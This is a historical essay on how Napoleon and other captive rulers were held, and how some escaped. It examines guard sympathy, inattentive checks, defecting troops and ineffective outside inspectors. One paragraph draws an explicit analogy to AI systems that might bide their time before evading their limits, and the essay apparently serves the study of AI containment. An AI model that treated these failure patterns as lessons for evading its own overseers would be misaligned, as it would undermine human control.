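Before leaving England, Lowe told Castlereagh that he saw no way for Napoleon to escape except through a mutiny of the garrison. The fear was reasonable, since Company soldiers had mutinied on the island in 1811. Yet Lowe kept adding sentries, which was no protection against a mutiny.

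### From sovereign to prisoner

Napoleon had gone to Elba as a sovereign under a treaty. In *Prometheus caged*, the legal historian Rowe (2023) describes how Napoleon's captors improvised the steps that made him a prisoner.

On 13 March 1815, after Napoleon had landed in France, the powers meeting at Vienna declared that he had placed himself outside civil and social relations and exposed himself to "public vengeance". Rowe finds little in the legal treatises of the time to suggest that foreign governments could strip a man of all legal protection by announcement. The Prussians took the declaration to mean that they could execute him, but the British refused to take part. Castlereagh would have liked the French to try him, but doubted that the restored king was strong enough.

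Napoleon had boarded a British ship of his own accord and invoked the protection of English law. It was hard to call him a prisoner of war, because the Allies had declared war on him personally, no state of war existed between Britain and France, and he had given himself up freely. It was also hard to call him a pirate, because the French had taken him back as their ruler. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, fell back on necessity, arguing that the safety of every other country justified an exception to the ordinary rules.

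While Napoleon was aboard the *Bellerophon* off Plymouth, newspapers and barristers called for a writ of habeas corpus, which would have required the government to justify his detention to a judge. A lawyer named Mackenrot instead obtained a subpoena calling him as a witness in a libel case. The government kept Napoleon off English soil and sent him away without a trial.

Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed an agreement on Napoleon's custody on 2 August 1815 (UK Parliament, *Convention between Great Britain and Austria, Prussia and Russia*). It made him their common prisoner and gave Britain custody of him. One Act of Parliament authorised his detention and another regulated contact with St Helena, but neither received royal assent until 11 April 1816, nearly nine months after his surrender. The American legation in London soon sent copies of both Acts to Washington with a despatch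 (Massachusetts Historical Society, *15 May 1816*). The Americans had an interest in the matter because they had just lost their right to call at the island for water.

The 1814 treaty was clear and gave Campbell no right to hold Napoleon on Elba. In 1815 the British had very little legal basis for holding him on the *Bellerophon*, but they had physical possession of him, and no judge could reach him. Parliament changed the law before anyone could argue the case properly. Napoleon had been able to bargain in 1814, but by 1815 he had nothing left to offer.

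### Who gave the orders

The chain of command was muddled on paper. Under an informal agreement, the Crown chose the governor and the Company appointed him. The Company also agreed to keep paying the island's average cost over the previous three years, and the Crown paid the rest. One of the 1816 Acts expressly preserved the Company's rights over St Helena. Ministers told Lowe to send his reports to the head of the Board of Control, the government body that supervised the Company. But the board had authority only over the East Indies, and St Helena is in the Atlantic. George Canning, who then headed it, wrote that it was "very difficult to say" on what authority anyone at home was responsible. He suggested that Lowe write directly to Lord Bathurst, the secretary of state for war and the colonies, who became Lowe's real superior.

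The Company left Lowe alone until late 1818 and then began to obstruct him. Edward Parry, one of its directors, wrote privately to Lowe's subordinates, encouraging them to oppose him. In May 1819 the Company removed Sir George Bingham from the island's council to make room for one of its own officials. Bingham, who commanded all the troops and was to succeed Lowe if necessary, took offence, resigned his command and left the island. Chaplin dates his departure to 30 May 1819 and his replacement's arrival to 23 August 1820, so the garrison had no general for nearly fifteen months. During the first of those months, Nicholls was still walking the garden at Longwood, unable to find the prisoner.

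The Crown, the East India Company and the navy quarrelled about money, rank and patronage, but this didn't help Napoleon escape, because none of them wanted him free and every sentry had orders to stop him.

The other powers had arranged to check that Britain was doing its job. Russia, Austria and France sent commissioners to confirm that Napoleon was on the island, but Prussia sent no one. Selin notes that Napoleon refused to receive any of them. Receiving them would have meant accepting that he was the Allies' prisoner, and he had a low opinion of Montchenu, the French commissioner, whom he thought typical of the old nobility. The commissioners could inspect the roads, camps and ships, and Montchenu did so in detail, but to confirm that Napoleon was there they had to rely on Lowe, who relied on an officer peering through windows. The outside check therefore depended on the people the commissioners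 had come to check.

### What it cost

Chaplin prints the island's accounts for 1817, which come to £243,675. The garrison cost £206,015, about 85 per cent of the total, and Napoleon's household cost £11,678, less than 5 per cent.

Some of this money would have been spent on St Helena anyway. In 1815, before most of the new establishment was in place, the Company spent £106,345 there. If the two sets of accounts cover the same things, the captivity added about £137,000 a year. The real figure was higher, because the 1817 accounts include only £1,821 for a "marine department", too little to keep a naval squadron at sea.

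Ministers nevertheless tried to economise on Napoleon's household. Cockburn had found by trial that it cost between £13,000 and £15,000 a year, but ministers allowed only £8,000. Lowe raised this on his own responsibility to £12,000, the same amount as his salary. Even the highest of these figures was much less than the cost of the soldiers.

Chaplin puts the island's 1820 population at 7,998, of whom more than one in four were soldiers (1,483 of the Crown's and 698 of the Company's, or 2,181 in all). Dash gives 2,800 men and 500 cannon but no date, so the two troop figures may describe different years. Estimates of Napoleon's forces on Elba also vary. Campbell estimated 1,050 men, while the introduction to *Napoleon Banished* (Ussher and Mills, 1955), a collection of two naval officers' papers, gives 1,600.

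| | Elba, 1814–15 | St Helena, 1815–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Four to five miles from the Italian coast | About 1,200 miles from Africa and 2,000 from Brazil |
| Status | Sovereign for life, by treaty | Prisoner of four powers in British custody; under an Act of Parliament from April 1816 |
| Soldiers | 1,050 (Campbell) or 1,600 (Ussher and Mills), under Napoleon's command | 2,181 in 1820 (Chaplin) or 2,800 (Dash), under his captors' command |
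| Ships | Four armed vessels of his own; occasional British visits and French patrols | None of his own; a permanent British squadron, 11 ships by Dash's figure |
| Observer's powers | Campbell could report, but not restrain him | The orderly officer had orders to see him daily and troops to call on |
| Permitted contacts | No limits on letters or visitors | Visitors by pass; letters through the governor |
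| Cost to the captors | Very little; France never paid the promised pension | £243,675 in 1817, including the island's ordinary expenses |
| Duration and end | Ten months; escape | Five and a half years; death |

### Did the regime hold him, or did he stay?

This comparison is a poor experiment because every factor in the table changed at once, as did several that are not in it, including the situation in France. In March 1815 Napoleon could count on an army of his own veterans under an unpopular king, whereas after Waterloo foreign troops occupied the country until 1818. An escape from St Helena would have been much harder and would also have gained him much less.

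Napoleon's health was worse on St Helena than on Elba. He spent hours in bed and in the bath, and by the end he was dying. Illness could explain why he stayed put in 1820, but it is a weaker explanation for 1816. He had grown very fat on Elba, and people who saw him in the spring of 1815 thought him ill and slow, yet he had still sailed past the patrols and reached Paris in three weeks.

Napoleon stayed on St Helena even though parts of the regime broke down. The orderly officer lost sight of him for days at a time, the garrison went more than a year without its general, and the commissioners never verified anything. These failures show only that either the sea, the cliffs and the ships were enough to hold him without the daily sighting, or he was not trying to leave.

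Montholon's memoirs, which Selin quotes, support the view that Napoleon was not trying to escape. Montholon describes an offer made in 1820 by a captain returning from the Indies, who would pick Napoleon up by boat at an agreed point on the coast. The captain wanted nothing for himself, but asked a million francs for an unnamed person who would get Napoleon safely from Longwood to the shore, payable once Napoleon had landed in America. Napoleon refused. When someone put another plan to him, he listened without interest and called for a historical dictionary. Las Cases also had a scheme, which General Gourgaud, a fellow exile, thought practicable. Napoleon went through its chances and said he would decline even if every one were favourable.

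He said that if he went to America, Bourbon agents would murder him within six months, or else people would forget him. If he stayed, his martyrdom might win back the crown for his son. He also hoped that a new government in London or Paris would let him come home, and for a time he counted on Princess Charlotte, the heir presumptive to the British throne, who died in 1817.

Montholon was a loyal follower writing long after the events, and the story was better if Napoleon had chosen martyrdom than if he had been beaten and unable to escape. A different version reached the Allies in 1818, when the Russian government reported that Napoleon had been offered a workable escape plan and had postponed it. The source was Gourgaud, who had left the island in March and liked telling Lowe alarming stories. Neither man is a good witness to what Napoleon privately intended.

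Even if Montholon reported Napoleon accurately, Napoleon's refusals to escape do not show that the barriers were unnecessary. Montholon himself thought that an escaper would have to hide all day in a ravine and climb down to the sea by night, with a hundred chances of breaking his neck. Napoleon may simply have judged the odds correctly. His captors were partly responsible for his reluctance, because they had closed every other route.

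Better evidence comes from Rochefort in July 1815, before any of these barriers existed. Napoleon's brother Joseph, who looked like him, offered to change places with him so that he could sail on an American ship. Young naval officers volunteered to take him through the blockade in a small boat. The captain of one of two French frigates nearby proposed to attack the British ship while Napoleon escaped in the other. *Napoleon on St Helena* calls the blockade impregnable, but Captain Maitland, who commanded the *Bellerophon*, later admitted that the frigates had had a fair chance. Napoleon, who had risked everything to leave Elba less than five months earlier, hesitated for days, said that disguise was beneath his dignity, and surrendered.

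The historian Emilio Ocampo, whom Dash quotes, offers an explanation that fits both decisions. In his view, captivity did not subdue Napoleon's ambition, but Napoleon refused from the start any scheme that needed a disguise or physical effort, because being caught running away like a common criminal would have humiliated him. He would leave only "with his hat on his head and his sword at his side", though he would have accepted an organised invasion to fetch him.

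Napoleon had left Elba in much that style, on his own brig and among his own soldiers. He did not always insist on it, and had worn a disguise on the journey to Elba in 1814 because he was afraid of being lynched. Still, the regime on St Helena and his own preferences seem to have worked together. The British took away his ships, his guard and his authority over the port, and so removed the kind of escape he was willing to attempt. He could still have tried to climb down a cliff by rope to a small boat at night, but he did not want to leave that way.

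If this is right, the most useful changes were depriving Napoleon of his own forces and putting the people around him under someone else's orders. Distance came next, because it gave the navy time to act and ruled out a quick landing in France. The closest watching at Longwood probably added least to security, and it caused much of the quarrelling. This ranking is a judgement, and a younger or less proud prisoner might have proved it wrong.

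Britain used St Helena again around 1900 to hold prisoners from the Boer War in South Africa. A former seaman who commented on Selin's article wrote that some of them tried to escape and that he knew of none who succeeded. This is thin evidence, but it slightly supports the idea that the island itself helped prevent escape, because most of those men would have been fitter than Napoleon and had no imperial dignity to protect.

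Napoleon himself never tried to escape, so his five and a half years on St Helena reveal little about whether a determined attempt would have succeeded. Developers face the same difficulty with an AI system that has never tried to get around its limits. Its good record may reflect strong safeguards, no wish to escape, or a judgement that no opportunity so far has been good enough.

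## How often captive rulers escaped or returned to power

Napoleon escaped from Elba but died in captivity on Saint Helena, so his case alone cannot show whether escape was common among captive rulers. Scholars have counted the fates of several thousand rulers, usually to explain why leaders start wars or how violence among the powerful declined. Their counts give a fair idea of how often fallen rulers were imprisoned, exiled or killed, but almost no information about what happened to them in prison.

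### What the datasets record

The largest collection is Archigos. One version lists more than 3,000 political leaders who held power between 1875 and 2004, and a later version runs to the end of 2015. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, reports that the collection covers 188 countries. It records when and how each leader entered and left office, any earlier terms, and what happened to them afterwards.

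*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) analysed 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of the 1,298 who left office by the rules, for example after losing an election, 92 per cent came to no harm in the following year. Another 473 lost office irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and civil wars. Of these, 93 (20 per cent) went unpunished, 192 went into exile, 105 were jailed and 83 were killed.

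Another 33 leaders went to jail after leaving office in other ways, bringing the total to 138. This is the closest thing to a full count of captive rulers for those years. But Goemans recorded only the most severe punishment each leader received, so a president who was jailed for nine months and then executed counts as killed. He also followed leaders for only one year after they left office, so that the punishment would reflect what they did in office rather than afterward. A president arrested after eighteen months therefore counts as unpunished. "Jail" includes house arrest, and the data don't record who the guards were, whether letters got through, or whether anyone tried to escape.

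These figures are therefore not enough to calculate an escape rate. But Archigos records leaders' earlier terms in office, so a researcher could use it to check how many of the jailed leaders ruled again.

Exile is better documented. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) followed 91 leaders who went abroad after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Of these, 53 had returned home, after an average of 2,416 days, or more than six and a half years. Of the 53, 58 per cent held public office again and a further 19 per cent led the state again. That second group was about ten people, or roughly one in nine of all 91 exiles. More than 70 per cent of those who went home had the permission of the government there, unlike Napoleon when he landed at Golfe-Juan.

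*Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025), the published version, states the result more strongly, concluding that most exiled leaders "return home and resume power". The 2022 counts support this only loosely, since about 41 of the 91 resumed power even if a cabinet post or the leadership of a party counts. Exiles usually have money, a telephone and a host who is not holding them captive, so the numbers are a rough guide to what fallen leaders do when nobody confines them.

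*Leader Comebacks* (2012), a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, describes work by Kerim Can Kavakli on leaders of all kinds. Leaders in parliamentary democracies were more than twice as likely to return to power as those in presidential systems or non-democracies. Comebacks were rare in non-democracies partly because new rulers punished old ones. This is mild evidence that punishment prevents comebacks, but it doesn't show how well prison alone does so, because the punishments included death as well as prison.

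The best count for earlier centuries is of deaths. Eisner (2011), in *Killing Kings*, examined 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between AD 600 and 1800. About 22 per cent died violently. About 15 per cent were murdered, or roughly ten for every thousand years of rule. If the risk had been constant, a king who reigned for twenty years would have had nearly a one in five chance of being murdered. But the risk fell over the centuries, and it was higher for a king whose predecessor had also been murdered.

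The most common motive for killing a ruler was to take the throne, according to Cambridge University, where Eisner works. Killings by neighbouring rulers came next, then revenge, then attacks by outsiders. These categories don't distinguish kings killed in captivity from kings killed while free. A deposed king who lived out his days in a guarded monastery would count as a natural death.

### Two emperors on the Oki islands

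The datasets don't record what happened to rulers after they were detained, so the remaining evidence has to come from individual cases. One pair of cases comes close to an experiment, because the same government sent two emperors to the same islands about a century apart.

From the late twelfth century, a military government called the shogunate ruled Japan from Kamakura, in the east, while the emperors kept their court and prestige in Kyoto. In 1221 Go-Toba, an emperor who had abdicated but still ran the court, called on Japan's warriors to overthrow the shogunate. The shogunate's army took Kyoto within about a month. The shogunate sent Go-Toba to the Oki islands, thirty miles or more off Honshu in the Sea of Japan. It gave his supporters' estates to its own followers and stationed deputies at Rokuhara, in Kyoto, to watch the court. Go-Toba spent eighteen years on the islands, devoting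 much of that time to poetry. In 1235 the shogunate refused a request to let him come home, and he died there in 1239.

Go-Daigo became emperor in 1318 and intended to hold real power. The shogunate uncovered his plots against it in 1324 and 1331, the second after a close associate betrayed him. He hid the imperial regalia in a mountain castle and raised an army, but the shogunate captured the castle and enthroned a rival named Kōgon. In 1332 it exiled Go-Daigo to Oki, where he stayed for about a year.

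The best-known story of Go-Daigo's escape is in the *Taiheiki*, a war chronicle from later in the century that has more literary than historical value. In it, a guard named Fujina Yoshitsuna tells him that loyal warriors are still holding out on the mainland and urges him to leave. Go-Daigo escapes by boat, and the crew hide him under a cargo of dried fish while pursuers search.

The events after his landing are more certain. Nawa Nagatoshi, a local warrior, took him in and helped him raise an army. The shogunate sent one of its leading generals, Ashikaga Takauji, to destroy it, but Takauji changed sides and captured the Rokuhara headquarters. Another defector, Nitta Yoshisada, then took Kamakura. The head of the Hōjō, the family that controlled the shogunate, killed himself there along with his relatives. All this happened in 1333, within months of the escape.

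Both emperors were in their early forties when they reached Oki, and both faced the same sea crossing to escape, but conditions on the mainland were very different. In 1221 the shogunate had just won a war and given the losers' land to its followers. If Go-Toba had reached the mainland, he would have found many of those estates held by men who had profited from his defeat. By 1333 a revolt was already under way and the shogunate's own generals were ready to desert.

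Go-Toba made no well-known attempt to leave, perhaps because he had worse prospects, tighter guards or less appetite for the risk. Go-Daigo was certainly willing to take risks. Takauji drove him from power in 1336 and demanded the regalia. Go-Daigo handed over a set that later turned out to be counterfeit, slipped out of Kyoto in January 1337 and established a rival court in the mountains at Yoshino. The two courts competed until 1392.

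### A locked palace in Beijing

The Zhengtong emperor of Ming China was held captive twice. In 1449 he led an army against the Mongols, and their leader Esen captured him at Tumu, north-west of Beijing. Three weeks later officials in Beijing enthroned Zhengtong's half-brother as the Jingtai emperor. This deprived Esen of much of the leverage over China that a captive emperor should have given him, and he released Zhengtong in 1450.

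Jingtai regarded his brother as a threat and confined him for more than six years in the Southern Palace, a compound inside the imperial city. According to traditional histories, Jingtai's men poured molten metal into the lock, passed food through a hole and cut down the trees beside the wall so that nobody could climb over.

Zhengtong's confinement failed because the succession was unsettled. In 1452 Jingtai bribed senior officials to accept his own son as heir in place of Zhengtong's. The boy died after about a year, and Jingtai refused to reinstate Zhengtong's son. When Jingtai fell seriously ill early in 1457, nobody knew who would succeed him. The general Shi Heng, the palace eunuch Cao Jixiang and the official Xu Youzhen decided to settle the matter themselves. On 11 February they led soldiers to the Southern Palace before dawn, broke in and carried Zhengtong to the throne. Officials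 arriving for the morning audience found him there. Jingtai died a month later. Xu became the senior grand secretary, the emperor's chief adviser, but Zhengtong later dismissed and banished him.

The men who freed Zhengtong worked for his captor, Jingtai, so Zhengtong himself did not have to cross any barrier or win over a guard. They had their chance because Jingtai was dying without an heir. Keeping Zhengtong in Beijing made him easy to watch but also kept him a short walk from the throne, and the plotters could hardly have fetched him from an island in one night. Jingtai might also have prevented the coup by naming his nephew as heir, since officials would then have had a lawful successor to wait for.

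### Twelve captivities

The table lists these three cases with nine others. Two of the captives were not deposed monarchs or dictators. Louis-Napoleon, Napoleon's nephew, was a pretender who had tried to seize power, and Imran Khan was prime minister of Pakistan until parliament removed him in 2022.

| Captive | Place | Years | Outcome | Part of the regime that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Toba | Oki islands | 1221–39 | Held; died there | Outside allies, whom the shogunate had crushed |
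| Edward II of England | Kenilworth and Berkeley castles | 1327 | Unclear; raiders may have freed him briefly, and he was probably a murder victim | Outside allies, and the captors' fear of them |
| Go-Daigo | Oki islands | 1332–33 | Failed; escaped and regained the throne | Outside allies already in revolt |
| Zhengtong emperor | Southern Palace, Beijing | 1450–57 | Failed; regained the throne | Insiders in the captor's own government |
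| Mary Stuart, queen of Scots | Lochleven Castle, Scotland | 1567–68 | Failed; escaped, then lost a battle | Insiders in the household |
| Mary Stuart | Castles and houses in England | 1568–87 | Held; execution | Guards, and control of her letters |
| Charles I of England | Several houses and castles | 1646–49 | Failed; got out once and helped start a new war; execution | Information channels |
| Napoleon | Elba | 1814–15 | Failed; escaped and regained power | Guards under his own command |
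| Napoleon | St Helena | 1815–21 | Held; died there | Guards and sea, and his dislike of a furtive escape |
| Louis-Napoleon | Fortress of Ham, France | 1840–46 | Failed; escaped, later emperor | Guards, who did not recognise him |
| Benito Mussolini | Several places in Italy | 1943 | Failed; headed a German client state | An outside ally with an army |
| Imran Khan | Prisons in Pakistan | From 2023 | In custody at the start of 2026 | Still open |

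Seven of the ten detention regimes failed, excluding Edward II, whose case is disputed, and Khan, whose captivity had not ended. This proportion is no use for estimating how often rulers escape, because writers may retell escapes more often than quiet captivities. If, hypothetically, 100 rulers were detained and ten escaped, and later writers retold all ten escapes but only five of the 90 quiet captivities, a reader of those fifteen stories would conclude that two in three captives escaped, when the true figure was one in ten.

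There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a captor who fears a rescue may kill the prisoner first. If the captives most likely to escape are also the most likely to die early, confinement looks more secure than it was. Richard II of England died in Pontefract Castle early in 1400, within weeks of a rising that aimed to restore him. He did not escape, but that hardly proves the castle could have held him for twenty years.

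Captors also guard their most dangerous prisoners most closely. The British were so strict with Napoleon on St Helena because he had escaped from Elba. This pattern makes strict detention look less effective than it is, just as intensive care wards have high death rates because they treat the sickest patients. A simple comparison could even show more escapes among well-guarded rulers than among badly guarded ones.

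Go-Toba's eighteen quiet years in exile are as ambiguous as Napoleon's time on St Helena, because either man may have considered a plan to escape or return to power and then dropped it. A prisoner would have wanted to hide such a plan, and writers of the time had little reason to record it.

### Killing instead of confining

Captors could often kill a deposed ruler, which prevented a return more surely than custody did. In Goemans's data, 83 of the leaders who lost power irregularly were killed within a year, against 105 who went to jail. Some of the 83 were never prisoners, because Goemans counts assassination as a way of losing office. Even so, killing was clearly not rare, though it may have become less common. Among rulers who left power in non-Western countries after 1989, 6.5 per cent went to jail and 2 per cent died by violence (Democratic Audit, 2016). That is more than three jailed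 for each one killed, against fewer than two in Goemans's full table, but the two samples cover different countries as well as different years.

A model by Debs (2010) offers a reason why rivals might kill a leader who loses power. The leader first decides whether to democratise. He and the rival factions then settle whether he leaves office and, if he does, whether he dies. Finally, the survivors divide the spoils. The leader would gladly promise to live quietly, but once he is safe nothing obliges him to keep his word. The greater his capacity for violence, the less credible his promise and the more likely he is to die when he falls.

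As described, the captor can either kill the leader or let him live, and imprisonment is not an option. A completely reliable prison would remove the difficulty, because nobody would need to believe the leader's promise. A captor who has a fortress but still kills a dangerous ruler may therefore doubt that it will hold him for as long as he is dangerous. The captor may also want revenge, to avoid the cost of holding him, or to end a rival dynasty, so the killing only suggests that he doubted the fortress.

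Some evidence favors imprisonment. In *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, Goldring and Matthews studied how dictators in 16 countries dealt with members of their own elite between 1922 and 2020. Prison was the most common punishment, and dictators were more likely to imprison dangerous rivals than to execute them. When a dictator executes a rival, the surviving elite learn that nobody is safe, which may push them into a coup. Prison avoids this problem and, unlike dismissal or exile, doesn't leave the rival free to plot.

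The two accounts can both be right because they concern different captors. An established dictator controls his prisons and has to worry about frightening his colleagues, while people who have just overthrown a ruler cannot be sure who will control the prisons next year. If so, a captor's trust in confinement depends mostly on how long he expects to stay in charge. Neither study tests this directly, but Jingtai's illness shows why a captor might worry about losing control.

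Some captors used both methods. Ivan VI of Russia lost his throne in 1741, when he was a baby, and grew up in confinement. By the 1760s he was in the island fortress of Shlisselburg, under guards with secret orders to kill him if anyone tried to free him. In 1764 a lieutenant in the garrison, Vasily Mirovich, tried, and the guards killed Ivan. The Russian government had water, walls and near-total secrecy to prevent a rescue, but it did not rely on them alone and used the orders as a tripwire.

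Execution could also end a threat that imprisonment could not. Mary Stuart had been held securely in England for almost nineteen years when Elizabeth I's government beheaded her. As long as she lived, Catholic plotters had a queen to put in Elizabeth's place.

Killing deposed rulers may well have prevented instability better than exiling them, at least in the short run. *I'll Be Back?*, a study of how deposed leaders affect politics at home, compares leaders who escaped abroad with leaders whom their opponents killed, and links exile to more instability. However, leaders who got out alive may have had more allies to begin with, and those allies could have caused trouble whatever happened to the leader. The study also leaves out imprisonment, the comparison most relevant to a captor.

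### What the failures have in common

A dozen cases can support only modest conclusions. Even if the ten settled captivities were a random sample, which they are not, seven failures would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 per cent for the true failure rate. Adding Richard II and Ivan VI, who belong in the table as much as anyone, would change the count from seven failures in ten to seven in twelve. Mary and Napoleon each appear twice, and the column on what decided each case relies on hindsight.

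Comparing pairs of cases is more informative than the total. Mary and Napoleon each escaped from one captor but not from the next, so the prisoner's character cannot fully explain the outcome. Go-Toba and Go-Daigo were exiled to the same islands, but only Go-Daigo escaped, so the physical barrier cannot fully explain it either.

Five of the seven failures came within about eighteen months of capture, perhaps because supporters are still organised early on and captors are still improvising. Mussolini was free in less than two months. But Zhengtong waited more than six years and Louis-Napoleon more than five, so rulers who had been held for years could still escape or return to power.

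In all seven failures the ruler had help from other people, but Mary also had willing helpers throughout her years in England, where she never escaped. The captor's weakness distinguishes the failures from the successes slightly better. The Kamakura shogunate was facing a revolt when Go-Daigo escaped from Oki, and Jingtai was dying when his predecessor retook the throne. The regent who held Mary at Lochleven had powerful enemies among the Scottish nobles. Charles I's captors in Parliament and the army were at odds with one another, the Allies had spent the winter before Napoleon's return quarrelling in Vienna, and Italy had just surrendered when German troops freed Mussolini.

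The apparent link between weak governments and escapes deserves some suspicion, because a government that loses its prisoner is bound to look weak afterwards. Elizabeth I also kept Mary, Queen of Scots, captive through a rebellion in 1569. Louis-Napoleon's escape from Ham in 1846 is a clear exception to the pattern, since the French government was fairly secure when he walked out past its soldiers in a workman's clothes.

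## Whether the guards stay loyal and alert

Guards can fail in at least four ways. They may come to pity the prisoner, stop paying attention, refuse an order to use force, or gradually, over months, start working for the person they guard. A captor has to consider these together, because preventing one can make another more likely.

### Sympathy at Lochleven

In June 1567 a group of Scottish lords captured their queen, Mary Stuart, and imprisoned her at Lochleven, a castle on an island in a lake north of Edinburgh. Its owner, Sir William Douglas, seemed a safe choice of jailer because he was Protestant like the lords and a half-brother of the Earl of Moray, who soon became regent for Mary's infant son.

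Sir William did not want to guard Mary. Pearce (2024) transcribes his memoir from the original Scots in *Memoir of William Douglas of Lochleven, 1559-1585*. Sir William wrote that the lords could agree on no other place, and that he took Mary only for "ane short space". In July she signed away her crown in his house, and he claimed he learned of it only afterwards. He asked the lords to relieve him before her son's coronation, but they gave him a new order to keep her.

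Women of the Douglas family guarded Mary and were constantly around her, according to Historic Environment Scotland (2020), which looks after the castle. Some of them slept in her bedchamber. This made it hard for her to slip away alone, but it also let her get to know her keepers over nearly a year. Sir William's younger brother George took her side, reportedly after he saw how the lords forced her to abdicate. A report sent to England described him as "in fantasy of love" with her. Willie Douglas, a young relative who served in the castle, also grew fond of her and smuggled her letters.

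On 25 March 1568 Mary left the castle dressed as her laundress, but the boatman recognised her and rowed her back. Moray banned George from the island, but George moved only as far as Kinross, on the shore, and one of Sir William's servants carried letters between him and Mary. On the evening of 2 May, while Sir William was at supper, Willie took the keys. Mary walked out in disguise and crossed the lake, and George met her with horses. George's party took Sir William's horses so he could not chase them.

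George may have had motives besides pity. Mary had granted him an income from some land early in her captivity, and there was gossip that he might marry her. But Sir William seems to have stayed loyal to the lords. He called the escape one of the greatest "displesures" of his life, and thanked God for the battle of Langside, which Mary lost eleven days after escaping. His account of the escape mentions neither George nor Willie, perhaps from embarrassment. The lords had picked a reliable man, but choosing him also meant entrusting Mary to his relatives and servants.

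### Inattention at Ham

Louis-Napoleon's guards seem to have been largely indifferent to him. The French government had held him in the fortress of Ham, in northern France, since 1840. In May 1846 workmen were busy inside. At about seven one morning he shaved off his moustache, pulled a workman's blouse and trousers over his own clothes, put on wooden shoes and walked out with a bookshelf on his shoulder. According to *Prince's Escape from Prison*, an old newspaper item, he passed several people, who took him for one of the painters. Some accounts add that he had bribed a mason for the clothes.

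The governor of the fortress, Demarle, made a point of seeing his prisoner several times a day. Henri Conneau, a doctor who shared the prince's captivity, told him the prince was ill and needed rest. Conneau had dressed a stuffed figure in the prince's clothes and laid it on the bed, and he left the door ajar. Demarle looked in and went away satisfied. He did not insist on entering the room until about eight in the evening, thirteen hours after the prince had left.

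Demarle was careful to check often, but he accepted poor evidence when he did. His sentries made a similar mistake. They expected workmen to come and go, so they did not look closely at a man carrying a shelf. More sentries with the same expectation might well have let him through too. Checking each workman's face against a list at the gate would probably have worked better.

The boatman at Lochleven stopped Mary because he knew her. A captor therefore has a reason to use guards who know the prisoner well, even though familiarity had also led George and Willie to help her.

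### Defection near Grenoble

Six days after Napoleon returned to France from Elba, a battalion of the Fifth Regiment of the Line blocked his way at Laffrey, south of Grenoble. In the familiar story, Napoleon walked up to the soldiers' levelled muskets, opened his coat and invited them to shoot their emperor, and they cheered him instead.

Callister (2023), in *Soldiers of the Fifth!*, checked the regiment's registers and found that most of the men had never served under Napoleon in person, which weakens the obvious explanation that they were his old soldiers. The regiment's 1,308 men had joined the army in 1808 on average, but it had spent much of the time since then in Italy, Dalmatia and quieter parts of Spain. Only 19 of the men had been in Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97, and 34 had come from the Imperial Guard. The local commander, General Marchand, chose the regiment because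 it was experienced and disciplined.

The two forces had been close together for several hours before Napoleon came forward, and his advance guard had used the time to urge the men of the Fifth to join them. When Captain Randon gave the order to fire, many of the soldiers apparently looked to their battalion commander, Lessard, for confirmation. Lessard said nothing. Callister writes that the men wavered and the first shouts of "vive l'empereur" went up only after this. The regiment's other two battalions changed sides soon afterwards, once the Seventh Regiment had gone over.

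Callister suggests that the army as an institution had taught even reluctant conscripts to admire Napoleon. Fear may also have mattered, since the battalion had 429 men on its books and faced more than twice as many. About 20 men of the regiment deserted in the next few days, so not everyone shared the enthusiasm. Still, Lessard's silence seems to have been decisive. Each soldier had to guess what the others would do, and the man they all looked to gave them no reason to shoot.

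An incident at Strasbourg in October 1836 supports this. Louis-Napoleon, in his first attempt to seize power, won over an artillery regiment and then appealed to the infantry. According to *Louis Napoleon's Early Career*, a chapter of a popular history, an old soldier had already knelt to kiss his hand when an officer ran up and shouted that the man was an impostor and no relation of the great Napoleon. This was false, but it made the soldiers hesitate until their colonel arrived, and the rising collapsed. As with Lessard, the outcome depended on what an officer did in the few seconds when his men were undecided. The officer at Strasbourg had an easier task, though, because the nephew was much less famous than his uncle and had no veterans of the Guard behind him.

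The same problem could have arisen at sea. According to Hansard, Abercrombie told the Commons that if the French government had sent ships to watch Elba, their crews' loyalty "would have been put to a very severe test". After Laffrey, it is hard to be sure that the sailors on the French patrols would have fired on Napoleon.

A captor gets little warning of this kind of failure. The Fifth had a good record, but until someone ordered it to shoot Napoleon, there was almost no way to tell from that record whether it would. Sending two more battalions would not have helped much if the men in them felt the same way. The British had an advantage on St Helena regardless of numbers, because their soldiers had spent years fighting Napoleon and had never taken an oath to him.

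### The doctor at Longwood

Barry O'Meara, an Irish naval surgeon, was serving on the *Bellerophon* when Napoleon surrendered to her captain in July 1815. Napoleon's own doctor would not go to St Helena, so Napoleon asked for O'Meara, who spoke Italian. O'Meara agreed on condition that he remained a naval surgeon, paid by the British government. He was to treat Napoleon and report on his health to the governor, Sir Hudson Lowe.

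At first O'Meara was a useful source. He passed on some of what he heard at Longwood, Napoleon's house, and ministers read the gossipy letters he wrote to a friend at the Admiralty. But he saw Napoleon almost daily and came to dislike Lowe. By 1818 he was refusing to repeat private conversations, and Lowe suspected him of helping the household get round the rules. Chaplin dates his departure from Longwood to 25 July 1818. Back in London he accused Lowe of hinting that Napoleon's death would be convenient, and the Admiralty dismissed O'Meara.

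In his pamphlet *An Exposition of Some of the Transactions* (1819), O'Meara denied being a French partisan, complained that the navy had struck him off "without the shadow of a trial", and blamed the secret letters from Longwood on Lowe's threats. But by then he was putting Napoleon's case to the British public. The preface to the second edition has fresh news of Napoleon's swollen legs and bad mutton, which O'Meara had got from Laroche, a cook who had worked for Lowe before he worked for Napoleon.

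Money may have played a part. Napoleon's companion Gourgaud, an unreliable witness, recorded in his journal that Napoleon put O'Meara's goodwill down to money he had given him. Napoleon also liked to think that everyone had a price. O'Meara may also have simply been doing his job as a doctor. He believed that his patient was seriously ill and that the climate was making him worse. He seems to have been wrong to blame the liver, but a doctor who honestly held that view would have quarrelled with Lowe even without the money.

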